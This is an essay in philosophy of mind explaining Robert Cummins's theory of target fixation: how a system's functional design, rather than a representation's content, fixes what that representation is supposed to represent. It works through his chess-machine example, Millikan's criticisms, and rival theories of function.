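# Target fixation: how a system's functional organisation determines what it can be about

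## What a target is, and how it differs from content

A mental representation is a state inside a thinking creature or a machine that stands for something. For example, a pattern of brain activity may stand for a cat, and a table of values in a computer's memory may stand for the layout of a chessboard. Cognitive science explains perception, planning and inference largely by how such states are processed, but it has left philosophy to explain what makes a state stand for one thing rather than another. Target fixation is one part of the answer. The term comes from the philosopher Robert Cummins and covers whatever determines what a representation is supposed to represent when a system uses it, as opposed to what it does represent. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), Cummins argued that other theories had failed to distinguish the two, and that this was why they had such trouble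 explaining how a mind gets anything wrong.

The general name for this property is intentionality, or aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The modern use of the word derives from Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon involves "a direction upon an object" (quoted in Segal, *Intentionality*). This is puzzling because the object need not exist. In the examples given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Billy can search for unicorns, but Andrew cannot kiss Kate unless she exists. Roderick Chisholm concluded that aboutness could hardly be a physical relation, since a physical relation can hold only between things that exist. The theories in that entry try to meet Chisholm's worry by completing the sentence "R has the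 content C because ..." without using words like "means" or "believes". Cummins accepts the same restriction, but because cognitive science uses representation to explain thought, so defining representation in terms of thought would be circular.

Any account of representation has to allow for mistakes. If a representation has the content *cat*, then using it to label a dog must misrepresent the dog, and many philosophers hold that a state that could not misrepresent would not represent anything. Suppose someone sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The person's brain state does the representing, its content is *cat*, and the newspaper is what the person is trying to represent. Cummins's term for what someone is trying to represent is *target*. Teleological theories, which derive content from biological function, are mostly attempts to explain where the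 content *cat* comes from, and they offer less explanation of why the newspaper is the target.

### The horse and the "cow"

The problem that error poses for theories of content is easiest to see in causal theories, which hold that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. If a horse on a dark evening causes someone to have a "cow" representation, the person should count as misrepresenting a horse as a cow. But if a representation means whatever causes it, this one cannot mean *cow*, because a horse caused it. Perhaps it means *cow or horse*, but then the person has made no mistake, because a horse is a cow or a horse. Any reason the causal theorist has for calling the episode an error is an equally good reason for revising the content until the error disappears. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of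 Mental Content* traces it to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor, himself a defender of causal theories. Johnson (2002) points out in *Structural Semantics* that little stops the disjunctions from multiplying. If one observer insists that the content of Ella's representation was *elm* and another that it was *elephant*, they can always compromise on *elm or elephant*.

One reply is that only reliable causes should count, and horses do not reliably cause "cow" representations. Cummins had already answered this in *Covariance II*, a chapter of his earlier book *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989). The horse must reliably have that effect in some circumstances, namely those in which it did, so a detailed enough description of the case will give conditions under which the connection is reliable. Some mistakes are also systematic. A person who always takes shrews for mice has a reliable connection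 between shrews and "mouse" representations.

Another reply restricts the theory to normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. This would exclude the dark evening, but not obviously everything else. Even in good light, a chain of causes connects the animal to the representation, including the image on the retina, and the theorist still needs a reason to pick out the animal. It is also unclear why the content should then be *dog* and not *dog in good light*.

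Fodor's own, more ingenious solution was that only the connection on which the others depend fixes the content. Shrews cause "mouse" representations only because they look like mice. So if mice did not cause "mouse" representations, shrews would not either, but if shrews stopped causing them because the person had learned to tell the two animals apart, mice would still cause them. The shrew connection therefore depends on the mouse connection, but not the reverse. Cummins objects that this asymmetry is an artefact of how one evaluates the two conditionals. The path from an animal to the representation can be cut either between the animal and the mousey look or between the look and the representation. The first cut, made for one animal, leaves the other animal's connection intact, whichever animal one starts with. The second stops both animals from causing the representation. To get Fodor's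 result, one has to make the second cut for mice and the first for shrews. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against doing this, but he complains that the outcome no longer explains why the representation means *mouse*, even if it gives the right verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed way of separating the causes that fix content from those that do not.

### The chess machine

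By 1996 Cummins was, in his own words, tired of the disjunction problem. He began instead with a mistake and tried to work out what has to be in place for it to be one, rather than first building a theory of representation and then checking whether it allowed mistakes. He conceded that this might only move the problem elsewhere.

Cummins's main example is a chess machine near the end of a game. It stores positions in a matrix, POS(row, column). In the starting position, P1, the matrix has POS(1,7) = k, POS(2,6) = B, POS(3,5) = KN and POS(3,7) = K, with 0 everywhere else, so the opponent's king, in lower case, stands alone against the machine's bishop, knight and king. A subroutine called LOOK-AHEAD works through possible continuations and predicts that the opponent's king will move into the corner, k-kr1. The king would then have no safe square to move to, and a careless reply would produce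 stalemate, a draw in which the player to move is not in check but has no legal move. To prevent this, LOOK-AHEAD tests moving the machine's own king away, K-KB5, after which the opponent's king can step out again, k-kr2. (The book's text has K-KB5 and its diagram K-KB4, which are the same square counted from opposite ends of the board.) Cummins calls the whole series of moves M.

To evaluate M, LOOK-AHEAD requires a matrix for the position after M, which is P2. By the rules of chess, that matrix should put the opponent's king at (2,8) and the machine's king at (4,6), with the bishop and knight where they were. But suppose LOOK-AHEAD instead constructs R3, a matrix that represents a different position, P3, which is a stalemate. The subroutine then classifies M as leading to stalemate and rejects K-KB5, a good move that the machine was evaluating as a way to avoid stalemate. The subroutine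 assessed R3 correctly, since P3 is a stalemate, but R3 represents P3 when the computation required a matrix of P2.

In Cummins's vocabulary, P2 is the *target* of R3, which is what R3 is supposed to represent on this occasion of its use. P3 is its *content*, which is what R3 in fact represents, whatever the machine uses it for. (Cummins holds that a representation represents whatever shares its structure, but the example does not depend on that.) An *application* is the result of aiming a representation at a target, so the machine has applied R3 to the position after M. Producing a representation is an *error* when the target on that occasion does not satisfy the representation's content.

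The machine "needs" a matrix of P2 in the sense that its program is designed to treat whatever matrix LOOK-AHEAD produces at that point as a matrix of the position after M. This design makes P2 the target. Cummins rejects the view that the target is whatever it would most benefit the system to represent. A machine can benefit from a mistake, for instance by misrepresenting the consequences of a move that it ought to reject on other grounds. The target explains why the machine constructed a matrix at that point, but explaining why it constructed R3 requires going through the history of the computation to find the fault.

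In this scheme, error is possible only because target and content are independent. If the content of R3 determined its target, the target would be P3 and the machine would have made no error; if the target determined the content, R3 would represent P2 and there would again be no error. Cummins credits Fodor with the formula that error occurs when someone applies a representation to something it is not true of. What a representation is true of is its content, and what someone applies it to is its target, so a theory must explain separately how each is determined. According to Cummins, causal theories give only one explanation. They take the cases in which a detector succeeds, where content and target coincide, and identify the content with the target. If the two are distinguished, a horse can be the target of a representation whose content is *cow*, and the content need not include horses.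 The distinction shows what kind of solution to the disjunction problem to look for, but it does not solve the problem, because a theory must still explain why the content is *cow*.

Cummins also uses "intentionality" more narrowly than Brentano did. He says that a representation *means* its content, while a use of a representation *intends* its target, and he reserves "intentionality" for the relation between the use and the target. This relation does not require a conscious intention; the chess machine has none. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose own 1984 theory makes similar use of biological function, treats "intended" here as a metaphor that a theory of function has to explain in literal terms. In *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, Millikan (2021) takes his central claim to be that a structure matching many things becomes about something only when a system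 applies it. She doubts that this differs fundamentally from her own earlier view.

A target is also different from a referent, which is the thing a representation refers to. Suppose a person looking in a mirror represents the right hand when the visual system's task is to represent the left. This is a mistake because the referent is the right hand and the target is the left. For the same reason, a representation's content cannot determine its target. A representation may have the content that its target is the Eiffel Tower, but that does not make the tower its target. A reader who understood the first clause of that sentence produced some such representation, and its target was the meaning of the clause.

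### True but wrong

Error differs from falsehood, so a theory of truth is not enough to explain it. The chess matrix can be in error even though an arrangement of pieces is neither true nor false. Cummins gives a better example, in which a student learns that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and also more easily in "superwords" (words together with pronounceable nonwords) than alone. Both facts are true, but the student remembers only the first. When asked in a multiple-choice exam which statement best describes the word-superiority effect, the student picks the one about words. That answer is true but wrong, because the target was the fact about superwords.

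Cummins traces the error to a single term. When the student stored the fact, the term should have picked out the class of superwords, but the student stored "words". No one could discover the error from the meaning of "words" alone, because the term correctly picks out the class of words. They would also have to know which class it should have picked out in that sentence.

Falsehood can also occur without error. A proof by contradiction begins by supposing something false, and a student who wrote down a truth at that step would have made a mistake. Similarly, a person who wants a room to be tidy usually has to represent it as tidy while it is still untidy. Since truth is not the opposite of error, Cummins uses the term *correctness* instead. An application is correct when the representation hits its target, whether or not the target is a fact.

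The next chapter of the same book, *More about Error*, adds that correctness comes in degrees, while truth does not, or not without well-known difficulties. One map of Chicago can be more accurate than another, but it is much harder to say how one sentence could be more true than another, even though people often talk of getting closer to the truth. Cummins suggests that accuracy relates a representation to its target, while truth relates a representation to the facts. A representation that gets closer to the truth is then a more accurate representation of a target that happens to be a true proposition. He also distinguishes accuracy from usefulness. A field mouse that flees from many harmless crows and never misses a hawk has an inaccurate way of recognising hawks, but it may live longer than a mouse with a slower, more accurate one.

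Johnson introduces the distinction between targets and contents with a bug in a program she once wrote to average five grades. The program set SizeOfArray to 5, started its count of grades at 0, and kept prompting for grades as long as the count was less than or equal to SizeOfArray. It therefore prompted for six grades, one for each count from 0 to 5, and the averages came out too low. For the sample grades 67, 98, 87, 56 and 71, dividing the sum by six gives about 63 instead of the correct 75.8. In Cummins's terms, one could say that the value 5 correctly represented the number of places in the array but was an error in the loop test, which needed 4, the last count at which a grade was still due.

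Cummins's version of Pavlov's dog also shows that the same representation can be right in one use and wrong in another. Rover has learned to expect food when a bell rings, so the sound of the bell reliably causes a "food" representation in him. This would be awkward for a crude causal theory, because bells are not food. Cummins's answer depends on which *intender* in the dog produces the representation, where an intender is a mechanism whose function is to represent a certain thing. If the intender's function is to represent the stimulus Rover expects next, the target is that stimulus, and "food" is correct as long as food is coming. If the bell caused the same representation in an intender whose function is to represent the sound Rover is hearing now, "food" would be an error. The representation, its cause and its content are the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the difference.

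### What a belief is made of

When the chess machine rejects the king move, it is natural to say that it believes the position after M is P3. No representation in the example means that. R3's content is only an arrangement of pieces, and the part of the belief that concerns the position after M comes from the target. If the mechanism that represents the current position had produced the same matrix, the machine would have believed that the current position is P3. Cummins adds that the machine could believe that the position after M is P3 even if it had no way of representing the whole proposition. Philosophers who follow Fodor would instead take the belief to involve a representation with exactly that content. On their view, to believe that it is raining is to have a representation that means *it is raining* in the right functional role, or, in the usual shorthand, in one's "belief box".

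The content of a belief is accordingly the content of an application, and Cummins writes it as a function of two arguments:

application content = f(represented content, target)

The content of an application is always that the representation hits its target. Applying r to t therefore has a true content and is correct if r represents t; otherwise its content is false and it is an error. This partly supports Fodor's side, because if every error is the falsehood of some application, a theory of truth for applications will pick out the errors. Cummins grants this but denies that it makes the distinction between target and content redundant, because one cannot tell from an application's truth conditions what the representation inside it means. If a theorist assigns the content of the belief to the representation, there is no separate target left for the representation to miss.

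An application is a belief or a desire because of what the system goes on to do with it. Cummins supports this by considering what we can retract. A person who learns that there is no cat on the mat can retract the belief that there is one, but it makes no sense to retract the representation of a cat, short of resolving never to think of cats again. So it must be the application that plays the role of a belief. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but Millikan notices that Cummins assumes an application has its content before it receives its role as belief or desire. She thinks the role helps to determine the content, and does so by a different principle for beliefs than for desires. She complains that Cummins never explains why this part of a representation's function should not affect its target. He does not argue the point at length when he sets out the scheme.

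How far human beliefs work like the chess machine's is an empirical question. One could build a system with a storage location for the properties of Socrates and put "philosopher" and "Greek" into it. The system would then have a lasting belief that Socrates was a Greek philosopher without storing any sentence to that effect. Cummins thinks it very unlikely that people have a mechanism just for Socrates, and he says nobody knows which mechanisms they do have. He concludes only that we cannot tell from a belief's content what representations a system needs in order to have it.

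Knowing what a system believes, and whether the belief is true, is not enough to identify the target of its representation. Two different mechanisms could produce the belief that the cat is in the basket. One has the function of representing whatever is in the basket, which is its target, and produces the belief by generating a representation of the cat. The other has the function of representing the cat's location, which is its target, and produces the belief by generating a representation of the basket. The belief has the same content in both cases, but different representations would count as errors. A representation of the cat, however accurate, would be an error for the mechanism that represents the cat's location, because a cat is not a location. A representation of the basket would likewise be an error for the mechanism that represents what is in the basket.

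Cummins concludes that a philosophy of mental content needs three theories, though most of his predecessors had hoped for one. A theory of representational content has to explain what makes something a representation and what gives it its content, and it must distinguish that content from the content of applications. A theory of application content has to explain how a representation and a target combine into something that can be the content of a belief. A theory of target fixation has to explain what makes it the function of producing a representation r, on a given occasion, to represent t, without appealing to what r represents.

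## Finding the mechanism that sets the target

Cummins holds that a mechanism he calls the intender sets a representation's target, rather than the representation's content. The intender's function determines the target, as it did in the case of Pavlov's dog. A simple visual system, for example, might have the job of representing the local spatial layout, meaning the sizes and shapes of nearby objects and their distances from one another and from the observer. Whenever that system produces a representation, the target is the layout around the observer at that moment. A poor representation has the same target as a good one, because a mechanism keeps its function even when it performs it badly.

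Intenders can contain smaller intenders. The visual system might have components whose function is to represent edges or corners, so finding that the system represents the layout would not identify every target in it.

The explanation starts with a mechanism that has a representational function. Each representation the mechanism produces takes its target from that mechanism. Philosophers call a repeatable pattern a type and each occurrence of it a token. The matrix R3 from the chess example is a type, and its content is P3 whenever it occurs, but the type has no target. The target of an R3 token is the position after M if the look-ahead routine produces it, or the current position if the mechanism that records the current position produces it.

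This is one of Cummins's disagreements with Fred Dretske, whose 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" derived a state's meaning from what it has the function of indicating. This allows for error, since a state can fail to indicate what it should. Cummins says his own theory has the same form, and that Dretske had in effect come close to defining a state's target rather than its content. However, Dretske assigned the function to a type of state, while Cummins thinks only tokens have targets. Cummins also denies that most representations have the function of indicating anything.

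Intenders are easy to confuse with the "belief box" and its counterparts for desire and other attitudes. Cummins added to the confusion in earlier work by using the word "BOX" for intenders and wrongly suggesting that belief and desire might be very abstract intenders. An intender determines what a representation is aimed at, whereas belief and desire differ in how the system then uses the representation. A chess machine might believe that the opponent's king is in the corner or have this as a goal, but knowing which is not enough to identify the target.

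### A variable as a model

Cummins's clearest model of an intender comes from programming. A variable is a named place where a program stores a value. Binding a value to a variable means storing it there, and evaluating the variable means looking up what it holds. A chess program might have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION. The intender is the part of the program that constructs a matrix and binds it to this variable. Other parts evaluate the variable when they have to work from the position on the board, for instance to list the legal moves.

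These other parts do not compare the matrix with the board. Suppose the program has lost its bishop, but a fault leaves the bishop in the matrix. The program will go on planning moves for the lost bishop, because every step that looks up CURRENT_POSITION treats the result as the current position. Cummins says that the program's logical design embodies an assumption about what evaluating the variable amounts to. This assumption consists in what the rest of the program does with the value, whether the value is right or wrong, and not in a belief that the program stores.

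Cummins remarks that programmers name variables after their targets. A name is good evidence of what the programmer had in mind, but it does not set the target. If someone renamed "CURRENT_POSITION" to "X17" throughout the program, every step would run as before and the target would be the same.

A second example shows how the same model separates a target from an attitude. To build a system that can believe it is hearing a bell, Cummins suggests giving it a variable for the current auditory stimulus. The system binds a "bell" representation to this variable and makes the binding available to the routines that draw inferences, but not to those that set goals. The current sound is the target because of the variable used, and the state is a belief rather than a goal because of which routines can use the binding. The system can now reason from the fact that the current sound is a bell, even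 though none of its representations has that content. The belief is short-lived, since the system overwrites the value when the sound changes.

Cummins considers it dangerous to say that the faulty chess matrix represents the current position "to the program", whatever it actually represents. He allows that the phrase can express the distinction between target and content, but people also use it to contrast what a symbol means in the program's own scheme with what it means to us. If a program used the letter K for knights, a human reader might misread its matrices, but the program would have made no error. That difference is between two contents and doesn't involve the target.

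### What the design settles and what the world settles

The function of the current-position mechanism does not settle where the pieces are. After each move the mechanism has a new target, although nothing in its design has changed. Two things therefore determine the target on a given occasion, and one can write this in the same way as the formula for the content of an application:

target on an occasion = g(function of the intender, state of the world)

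Cummins distinguishes narrow and wide aspects of target fixation in the chapter after *More about Error*. He takes the terms from a debate about content, in which narrow content depends only on what is inside a thinker and wide content also depends on the thinker's surroundings. The narrow aspect is that one of the machine's mechanisms has the function of representing the current position, which is a fact about the machine alone. The wide aspect is that the current position happens to be P1. Two identical machines playing different games would have the same targets in the narrow sense but different targets in the wide sense, so a matrix that was correct in one could be an error in the other.

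The difference between narrow and wide is not itself an error. Cummins makes this point about content. A person who thinks of water as a colourless drinkable liquid rather than as H2O has not thereby made a mistake. Similarly, "the current position" and "P1" can specify the same target, and an error occurs only when the content of a representation fails to match it. Anyone inspecting a system also has a practical reason to keep the two aspects apart. Studying the program can show that a matrix should represent the current position, but checking whether it does requires looking at the board.

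The formula must be read more broadly when the target is not actual. The position after M may never occur, because the machine may reject the moves. In that case, the world supplies the position from which the sequence starts, and the rules of chess determine the rest.

### Many targets from a finite design

A chess machine cannot have a separate built-in mechanism for every position it might consider, so Cummins nests intenders inside other intenders. In the chess example, the machine binds a variable, M, to a sequence of moves. Another variable, POSITION_AFTER_M, holds a matrix of the position that the sequence leads to. The machine cannot evaluate POSITION_AFTER_M until it has bound M, so the mechanism that supplies M is part of the mechanism that represents the position after M.

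The machine first binds M to the sequence k-kr1, K-KB5, k-kr2. The content of this application is that these moves are the sequence of current interest. The machine then binds POSITION_AFTER_M to R3. This second application contains the first, and its content is that the position after the sequence of current interest is P3. If the machine binds M to a different sequence, the same two mechanisms have a new target. With ten legal moves at each of three steps, M could take 1,000 values, and POSITION_AFTER_M would have a target for each, although some sequences lead to the same position. The design limits the number of targets only if it limits the length of a sequence.

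Cummins describes the resulting targets as productive and systematic, in Jerry Fodor's sense. They are productive because a finite set of parts can generate an unlimited number of targets, and systematic because a system that can aim at one target can also aim at related ones. For example, a machine that can consider the position after one legal sequence of moves can also consider the position after another.

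Nesting also explains how the student in the word-superiority example could have such a specific target. Nobody is born with a mechanism for representing the fact that people recognise letters more easily in superwords. Cummins supposes instead that the student has a mechanism for representing something like the best alternative in the current set of choices, and that the exam question supplies the rest. Such targets arise during processing, "perhaps by binding a lot of variables". Cummins is only sketching how a mind could do this, and he offers no evidence that human minds do.

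A real system may also fail to use everything its design permits. *More about Error* gives a parallel case from language. English grammar sets no limit on embedding clauses in the middle of other clauses, but listeners lose track at a depth of about three, apparently because short-term memory runs out. Nested intenders could well have a similar limit.

These examples lead to Cummins's general claim that a system's functional architecture determines which targets it can have. Functional architecture is the system's fixed design, as opposed to the information it holds at a given time. According to the chapter after *More about Error*, a full specification would list the system's intenders, its available representations, the cognitive functions that distinguish beliefs from desires and other attitudes, and the rules that take the system from one cognitive state to the next. Learning that the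 opponent's king has moved changes what the machine believes, but not what kinds of thing it can aim at. Adding a new basic intender would change the architecture, and with it the kinds of thing the machine can aim at.

The claim allows a system to have possible targets that it cannot represent, so a list of what it can represent may leave some of them out. *More about Error* calls an error "forced" when the system's scheme of representation contains nothing that would be correct. One of its examples is that people seem unable to see a human nose as concave. When someone looks into a hollow mask, the concave nose is still part of the layout that the visual system has the function of representing, even if the person cannot see it as concave.

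The claim depends on a firm distinction between a system's architecture and the information it holds. Programmers usually make this distinction by separating the program from its data. Cummins notes in the chapter after *More about Error* that connectionists, who model the mind as a network of simple connected units, need not accept it. When learning changes the strengths of a network's connections, the same change might alter both the information the network holds and what its parts are for. It would then be harder to say which targets the architecture had fixed.

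### What the system needs and what its design assumes

The position after M is the target in the chess example either because it is what the machine needs to represent in order to succeed or because it is what the machine "expects to find" when it reads the representation. Cummins endorses the second explanation. He means that the machine is designed on the assumption that what a certain intender produces will represent a certain thing, not that the machine literally expects anything.

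He gives two reasons against defining targets by success. First, success depends on much besides one representation, so there may be nothing the system could represent that would make it succeed. A chess machine in a hopeless position will lose no matter which matrix it constructs, but its matrix still has a target. Second, a machine can benefit from a mistake. The definition would then make the target whatever the machine had represented, so the representation would not count as a mistake.

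Another difficulty for the success account is that two different representations can serve equally well. In *More about Error*, Cummins mentions a process that has to determine only which of two nearby masses is greater. Representing the masses as weights might produce large numerical errors, but it would not affect the answer. The process would succeed with either quantity, so its success cannot show which is the target. The design of the process might show this, for instance if the process also passes its values to a calculation that works only with masses.

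These objections seem decisive against a definition based only on what happens to help, but they are less effective against Millikan's version. She defines a target as what the consumer, the part of the system that uses the representation, needs in order to perform its function properly when the representation guides it. It does not matter how the system actually uses the representation, or whether it wins. Even in a lost position, the routine that lists legal moves needs a matrix of the actual position to list the right ones, and a win that results from a fault is not produced in the way the machine was designed to win. Millikan thinks Cummins agrees with her here, and his first account of the chess machine does refer to what the machine "needs to represent" and what it "proceeds to use" the matrix to represent. Once "need" has this restricted meaning, the two accounts are much closer than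 his contrast suggests.

One of Cummins's own examples, in the chapter after *More about Error*, shows what still has to be decided. Light bends as it enters the water, so a trout sees an insect above the surface in a slightly wrong place. Cummins imagines a trout that represents the insect's true position but has a jumping routine that already compensates for the bending. The representation is correct, he says, but it does not help the trout, which presumably corrects for the bending twice and misses. He uses the example to argue that a correct representation need not be adaptive.

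But his verdict is not obvious if the target is what the reading routine is designed to receive. The jumping routine treats whatever it reads as the insect's apparent position, since otherwise there would be no reason to correct the value. By that standard, representing the true position is an error. It is correct only if the function of the mechanism that produces the representation sets the target, regardless of the routine that reads it. In the simplest cases, choosing between the producing mechanism and the reading routine makes no difference, and Cummins limits his programming illustration to variables with a single function. Johnson's grade-averaging program was not such a case, because it stored the number of places in the array, and the loop test treated that number as the last count at which a grade was due.

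The design account therefore gives a clear answer when the producer and its readers fit together. When they do not, we need a theory of what each part is for to decide which has gone wrong.

Millikan also complains that Cummins leaves out how the consumer reads a representation. A consumer is designed for representations with a particular form as well as a particular subject. Suppose the look-ahead routine numbers the rows of the board from one end, and the routine that evaluates positions numbers them from the other. The matrix may have the same structure as the position after M, but the second routine will process it as a different position. On her reading of Cummins, the application is correct as long as the structure matches the target, even if the system breaks down when it uses the matrix. She finds this peculiar, because his account makes correctness depend on the intended use while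 ignoring how that use is supposed to work. Her objection concerns whether the matrix hits its target and doesn't change what the target is, but it does mean that anyone studying a design should record how a routine reads a value as well as what the value is for.

### Why a representation cannot set its own target

Cummins's theory of error requires that a representation's content and target be able to differ, so he has to show that the content does not determine the target. He argues that the target of a particular use of a representation is whatever that use has the function of representing, and that this function does not depend on the representation's content.

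The second premise needs defending, because a representation's content might well have a function. Cummins grants this and credits the point to Ruth Millikan. The function of R3, as a type, is presumably to represent P3. But when the current-position mechanism produces R3, the function of producing it is to represent the current position, which may not be P3. So the function of the type can differ from the function of the use, and the target depends on the function of the use.

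The argument also applies to the representation that names the Eiffel Tower as its own target. Cummins points out that any number of different intenders could produce it, and its target would depend on which one did. In a reader, its target is the meaning of a sentence, but if a mechanism for representing the weather produced it through some fault, its target would be the weather. Its content is the same, and false, in both cases.

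A programmer could write a program that reads a label on each matrix and stores the matrix in the variable that the label names. A matrix labelled "current position" would then end up in CURRENT_POSITION. The label would affect the target, but only because the program has a routine that stores matrices according to their labels.

Nesting requires a similar qualification. The target of POSITION_AFTER_M depends on which sequence the machine has bound to M, so the content of one representation helps determine the target of another. This is compatible with Cummins's argument, which shows only that a representation's content cannot determine that same representation's target.

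Cummins thinks people are tempted by the opposite view because they confuse a target with a referent. The word "I" refers to whoever uses it, so in the sentence "I am rich" it may seem to pick out its own target. But suppose someone has to represent that Scrooge is rich and produces "I am rich" instead. This is an error even if the speaker is rich, unless the speaker is Scrooge. Nothing about the word "I" shows that the target was Scrooge rather than the speaker.

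The example of the hands in the mirror shows the same thing without language. The representation might match the right hand in every detail. If its target were just its referent, it would be correct, and no one could ever refer to the wrong thing.

The confusion is easier to make because an application can refer to its target. When the current position is P1 and the machine has R3 in CURRENT_POSITION, the application is about the current position, P1, but the matrix by itself is about P3. What the machine's state is about therefore depends on whether "state" means the matrix alone or the matrix in that variable.

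Millikan points to a way around the argument, which is to treat the place where the machine stores a matrix as part of the representation. The same pattern in CURRENT_POSITION and in POSITION_AFTER_M would then count as two representations, each including the feature that shows which position it is supposed to represent. Cummins's argument does not refute this proposal, because he assumes that a representation is something like a pattern, which a system can move without changing what it represents. That is a natural way to describe a program that copies matrices between variables, but it is a choice about what to count as the representation.

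### Identifying an intender

These steps apply the account to an unfamiliar system:

1. Start from a particular state on a particular occasion, and find the mechanism that produced it. The same pattern elsewhere in the system may have a different target.
2. Find the parts of the system that read the state. Work out what they would process any value in that place as a value of, and take that as the provisional target.
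3. Where possible, substitute a wrong value. If the later steps use it in the same way as a right one, the assumption belongs to the design and not to the value.
4. Check whether the target depends on other variables. If it does, find out what they hold and which mechanisms supply them.
5. State the target first as the design specifies it, such as "the current position", and then find out what meets that description now.
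6. Compare the producing mechanism with every part that reads its output. If they make different assumptions, leave the target open until you know what each part is for.
7. Do not rely on a variable's name, on what the state says about itself, or on whether the state is a belief or a desire.

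## Deciding what the mechanism is for

Suppose a chess program has a routine that constructs the matrix for CURRENT_POSITION but has always left out one bishop. If the routine's function is to represent the current position, its matrices are wrong whenever that bishop is on the board. If its function is whatever it regularly does, its target is the position minus that bishop, and leaving out the bishop is not an error. On Cummins's theory, the function of an intender (a mechanism for representing a certain thing) determines its target, so applying the theory here requires an account of what the routine is for. Philosophers have based accounts of function on what a part now contributes to a larger system, on the past effects that led to its selection, and on what a designer meant it to do.

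### What a part contributes

Cummins published his own account of functions two decades before the book on targets. For Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, a part's function is its contribution to a capacity of the system that contains it. To explain a complicated capacity, one breaks it down into simpler capacities and shows how their organisation adds up to the whole. In the definition that *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* restates, a function is always relative to such an analysis:

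*The function of x in a system S is to φ, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity to ψ, if x can φ in S and A adequately explains the capacity to ψ partly by x's ability to φ.*

A causal-role function is relative to a larger capacity. The heart's function is to pump blood relative to the body's capacity to supply its tissues with oxygen, but to make a thumping noise relative to a doctor's capacity to count a pulse by ear. Each claim is true, regardless of the heart's history, if the heart can do the thing in question and the analysis explains the larger capacity well.

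Cummins even denied that a part's function helps to explain why the part is there, because he thought the organism's genetic programme explains this. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan suspects that this is a mistake. If a trait helped an animal's ancestors to survive, the trait's effects are part of the reason the animal exists and has the trait, along with its genes. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* also argues against Cummins that functions can help to explain the presence of evolved structures. But Millikan adds that the mistake does not damage Cummins's definition, because it is meant to explain how a system works rather than why its parts are there.

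A more serious problem for targets is how much the definition leaves to the person giving the analysis. In Millikan's example of a washing machine, the analyst must first choose a capacity, since the same machine can clean clothes, warm the room and rattle the dishes in the cupboard. The analyst must also decide which conditions and inputs count, such as a level floor, a supply of about 110 volts, or a bucket of hot water poured in at the top, and which changes in the machine are damage. Cummins does rank analyses, treating one as more interesting if its component capacities are much simpler than the capacity to be explained and different in kind from it, and if their organisation is complex. This excludes trivial analyses, but several good ones may remain.

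The definition also makes failure hard to describe. Clouds have the function of producing rain in the cycle that refills lakes and rivers, but a cloud that produces none is not malfunctioning. A part that cannot do something does not have the causal-role function of doing it. The routine that always omits the bishop therefore lacks the function of representing the current position, so its matrices do not have that target.

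A routine that fails only when the machine overheats is a less clear case. It can represent the current position at ordinary temperatures, so its matrix on a hot day could count as a failure to exercise that capacity, but only if we decide to exclude hot days from the allowed conditions. If we include them, we find a different capacity, to produce one kind of matrix when cool and another when hot, and the routine exercises that one perfectly.

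According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some defenders of causal-role functions reply that biology does not need a notion of malfunction, and others say that abnormal functioning is just statistically unusual functioning. The statistical reply would help if only one copy of the chess program dropped the bishop, but not if every copy had the same fault.

The problem is easy to miss because Cummins explained his idea using circuit diagrams, flow charts and computer programs. Millikan observes in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* that a clothes dryer comes with a circuit diagram because the dryer may one day stop working as the diagram shows. The diagram describes the dispositions that the maker intended the dryer to have, which may not be the ones it has. Anyone who uses a chess machine's specification to determine the functions of its parts is already relying on more than causal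 roles. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that even explanations of how bodies and brains operate use a minimal notion of function and a notion of normal, proper function, neither of which is Cummins's original notion.

### What selection favoured

Other accounts define a part's function by its history. In the 1970s Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later conceded a counterexample in which a man grips a pole and the electricity running through him prevents him from letting go. By Wright's definition, the function of the man's grip is to let the electricity through. Many later versions require selection. A part's selected-effect function is, roughly, the effect by which earlier parts of its kind helped their owners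 survive and reproduce, and so helps explain why such parts still exist.

Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, describe Millikan's version, which she calls a *proper function*. An item can have a proper function because it is copied from earlier items that performed that function, and exists partly because they did. This is how a heart has the function of pumping blood. An item can also derive its function from the mechanism that produced it. A chameleon's colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching the animal's skin to whatever surface it is on. A particular skin pattern derives its function, hiding the chameleon on that surface, from the mechanism's function, even if no chameleon has displayed that pattern before.

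A theory of targets needs derived functions because a chess machine may construct a matrix that no machine has constructed before, and that matrix must still have a target. The function of an intender and the state of the world together determine the target, just as the chameleon's mechanism and the surface beneath it together determine the function of a new skin pattern.

Millikan defines a thing's proper function by its history rather than merely by its present properties or dispositions, so a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing, because it comes from a lineage of ears that did. By the same reasoning, an animal's visual system would keep its target even if it had never produced a correct representation. Millikan takes "proper" from the Latin for "one's own" and doesn't mean it as praise. The function is a standard only in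 the sense that a thing can depart from it.

Anyone who appeals to history must also say which history counts. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but flippers are no longer for flight, so some philosophers count only recent selection. Philosophers also disagree about which processes are forms of selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists natural selection, the copying of cultural items, conditioning and selection among neural connections, but reports no agreement on which to include. This matters for any intender an animal acquires by learning, because the intender would have no function without a suitable process in its past.

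*The scientific use of 'representation' and 'function'* (2008) raises a different objection. Cummins complained that most theories of content make explanations in terms of content empty, and this paper extends his complaint to current definitions of "function". If a heart's function is defined as the effect that explains why there are hearts, saying that hearts exist because of their function adds nothing. But the claim that hearts exist because they pump blood is still informative, so the objection seems to affect the general word "function" more than the particular explanations biologists give.

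### What a designer intended

The function of an artefact seems easier to identify. A computer's trackpad has the function of moving the cursor because somebody designed it to do that. Such a claim is true if the designer had the relevant intention, and a part can fail to do what its designer intended. The routine that leaves out the bishop has the current position as its target if the programmer meant it to represent that position.

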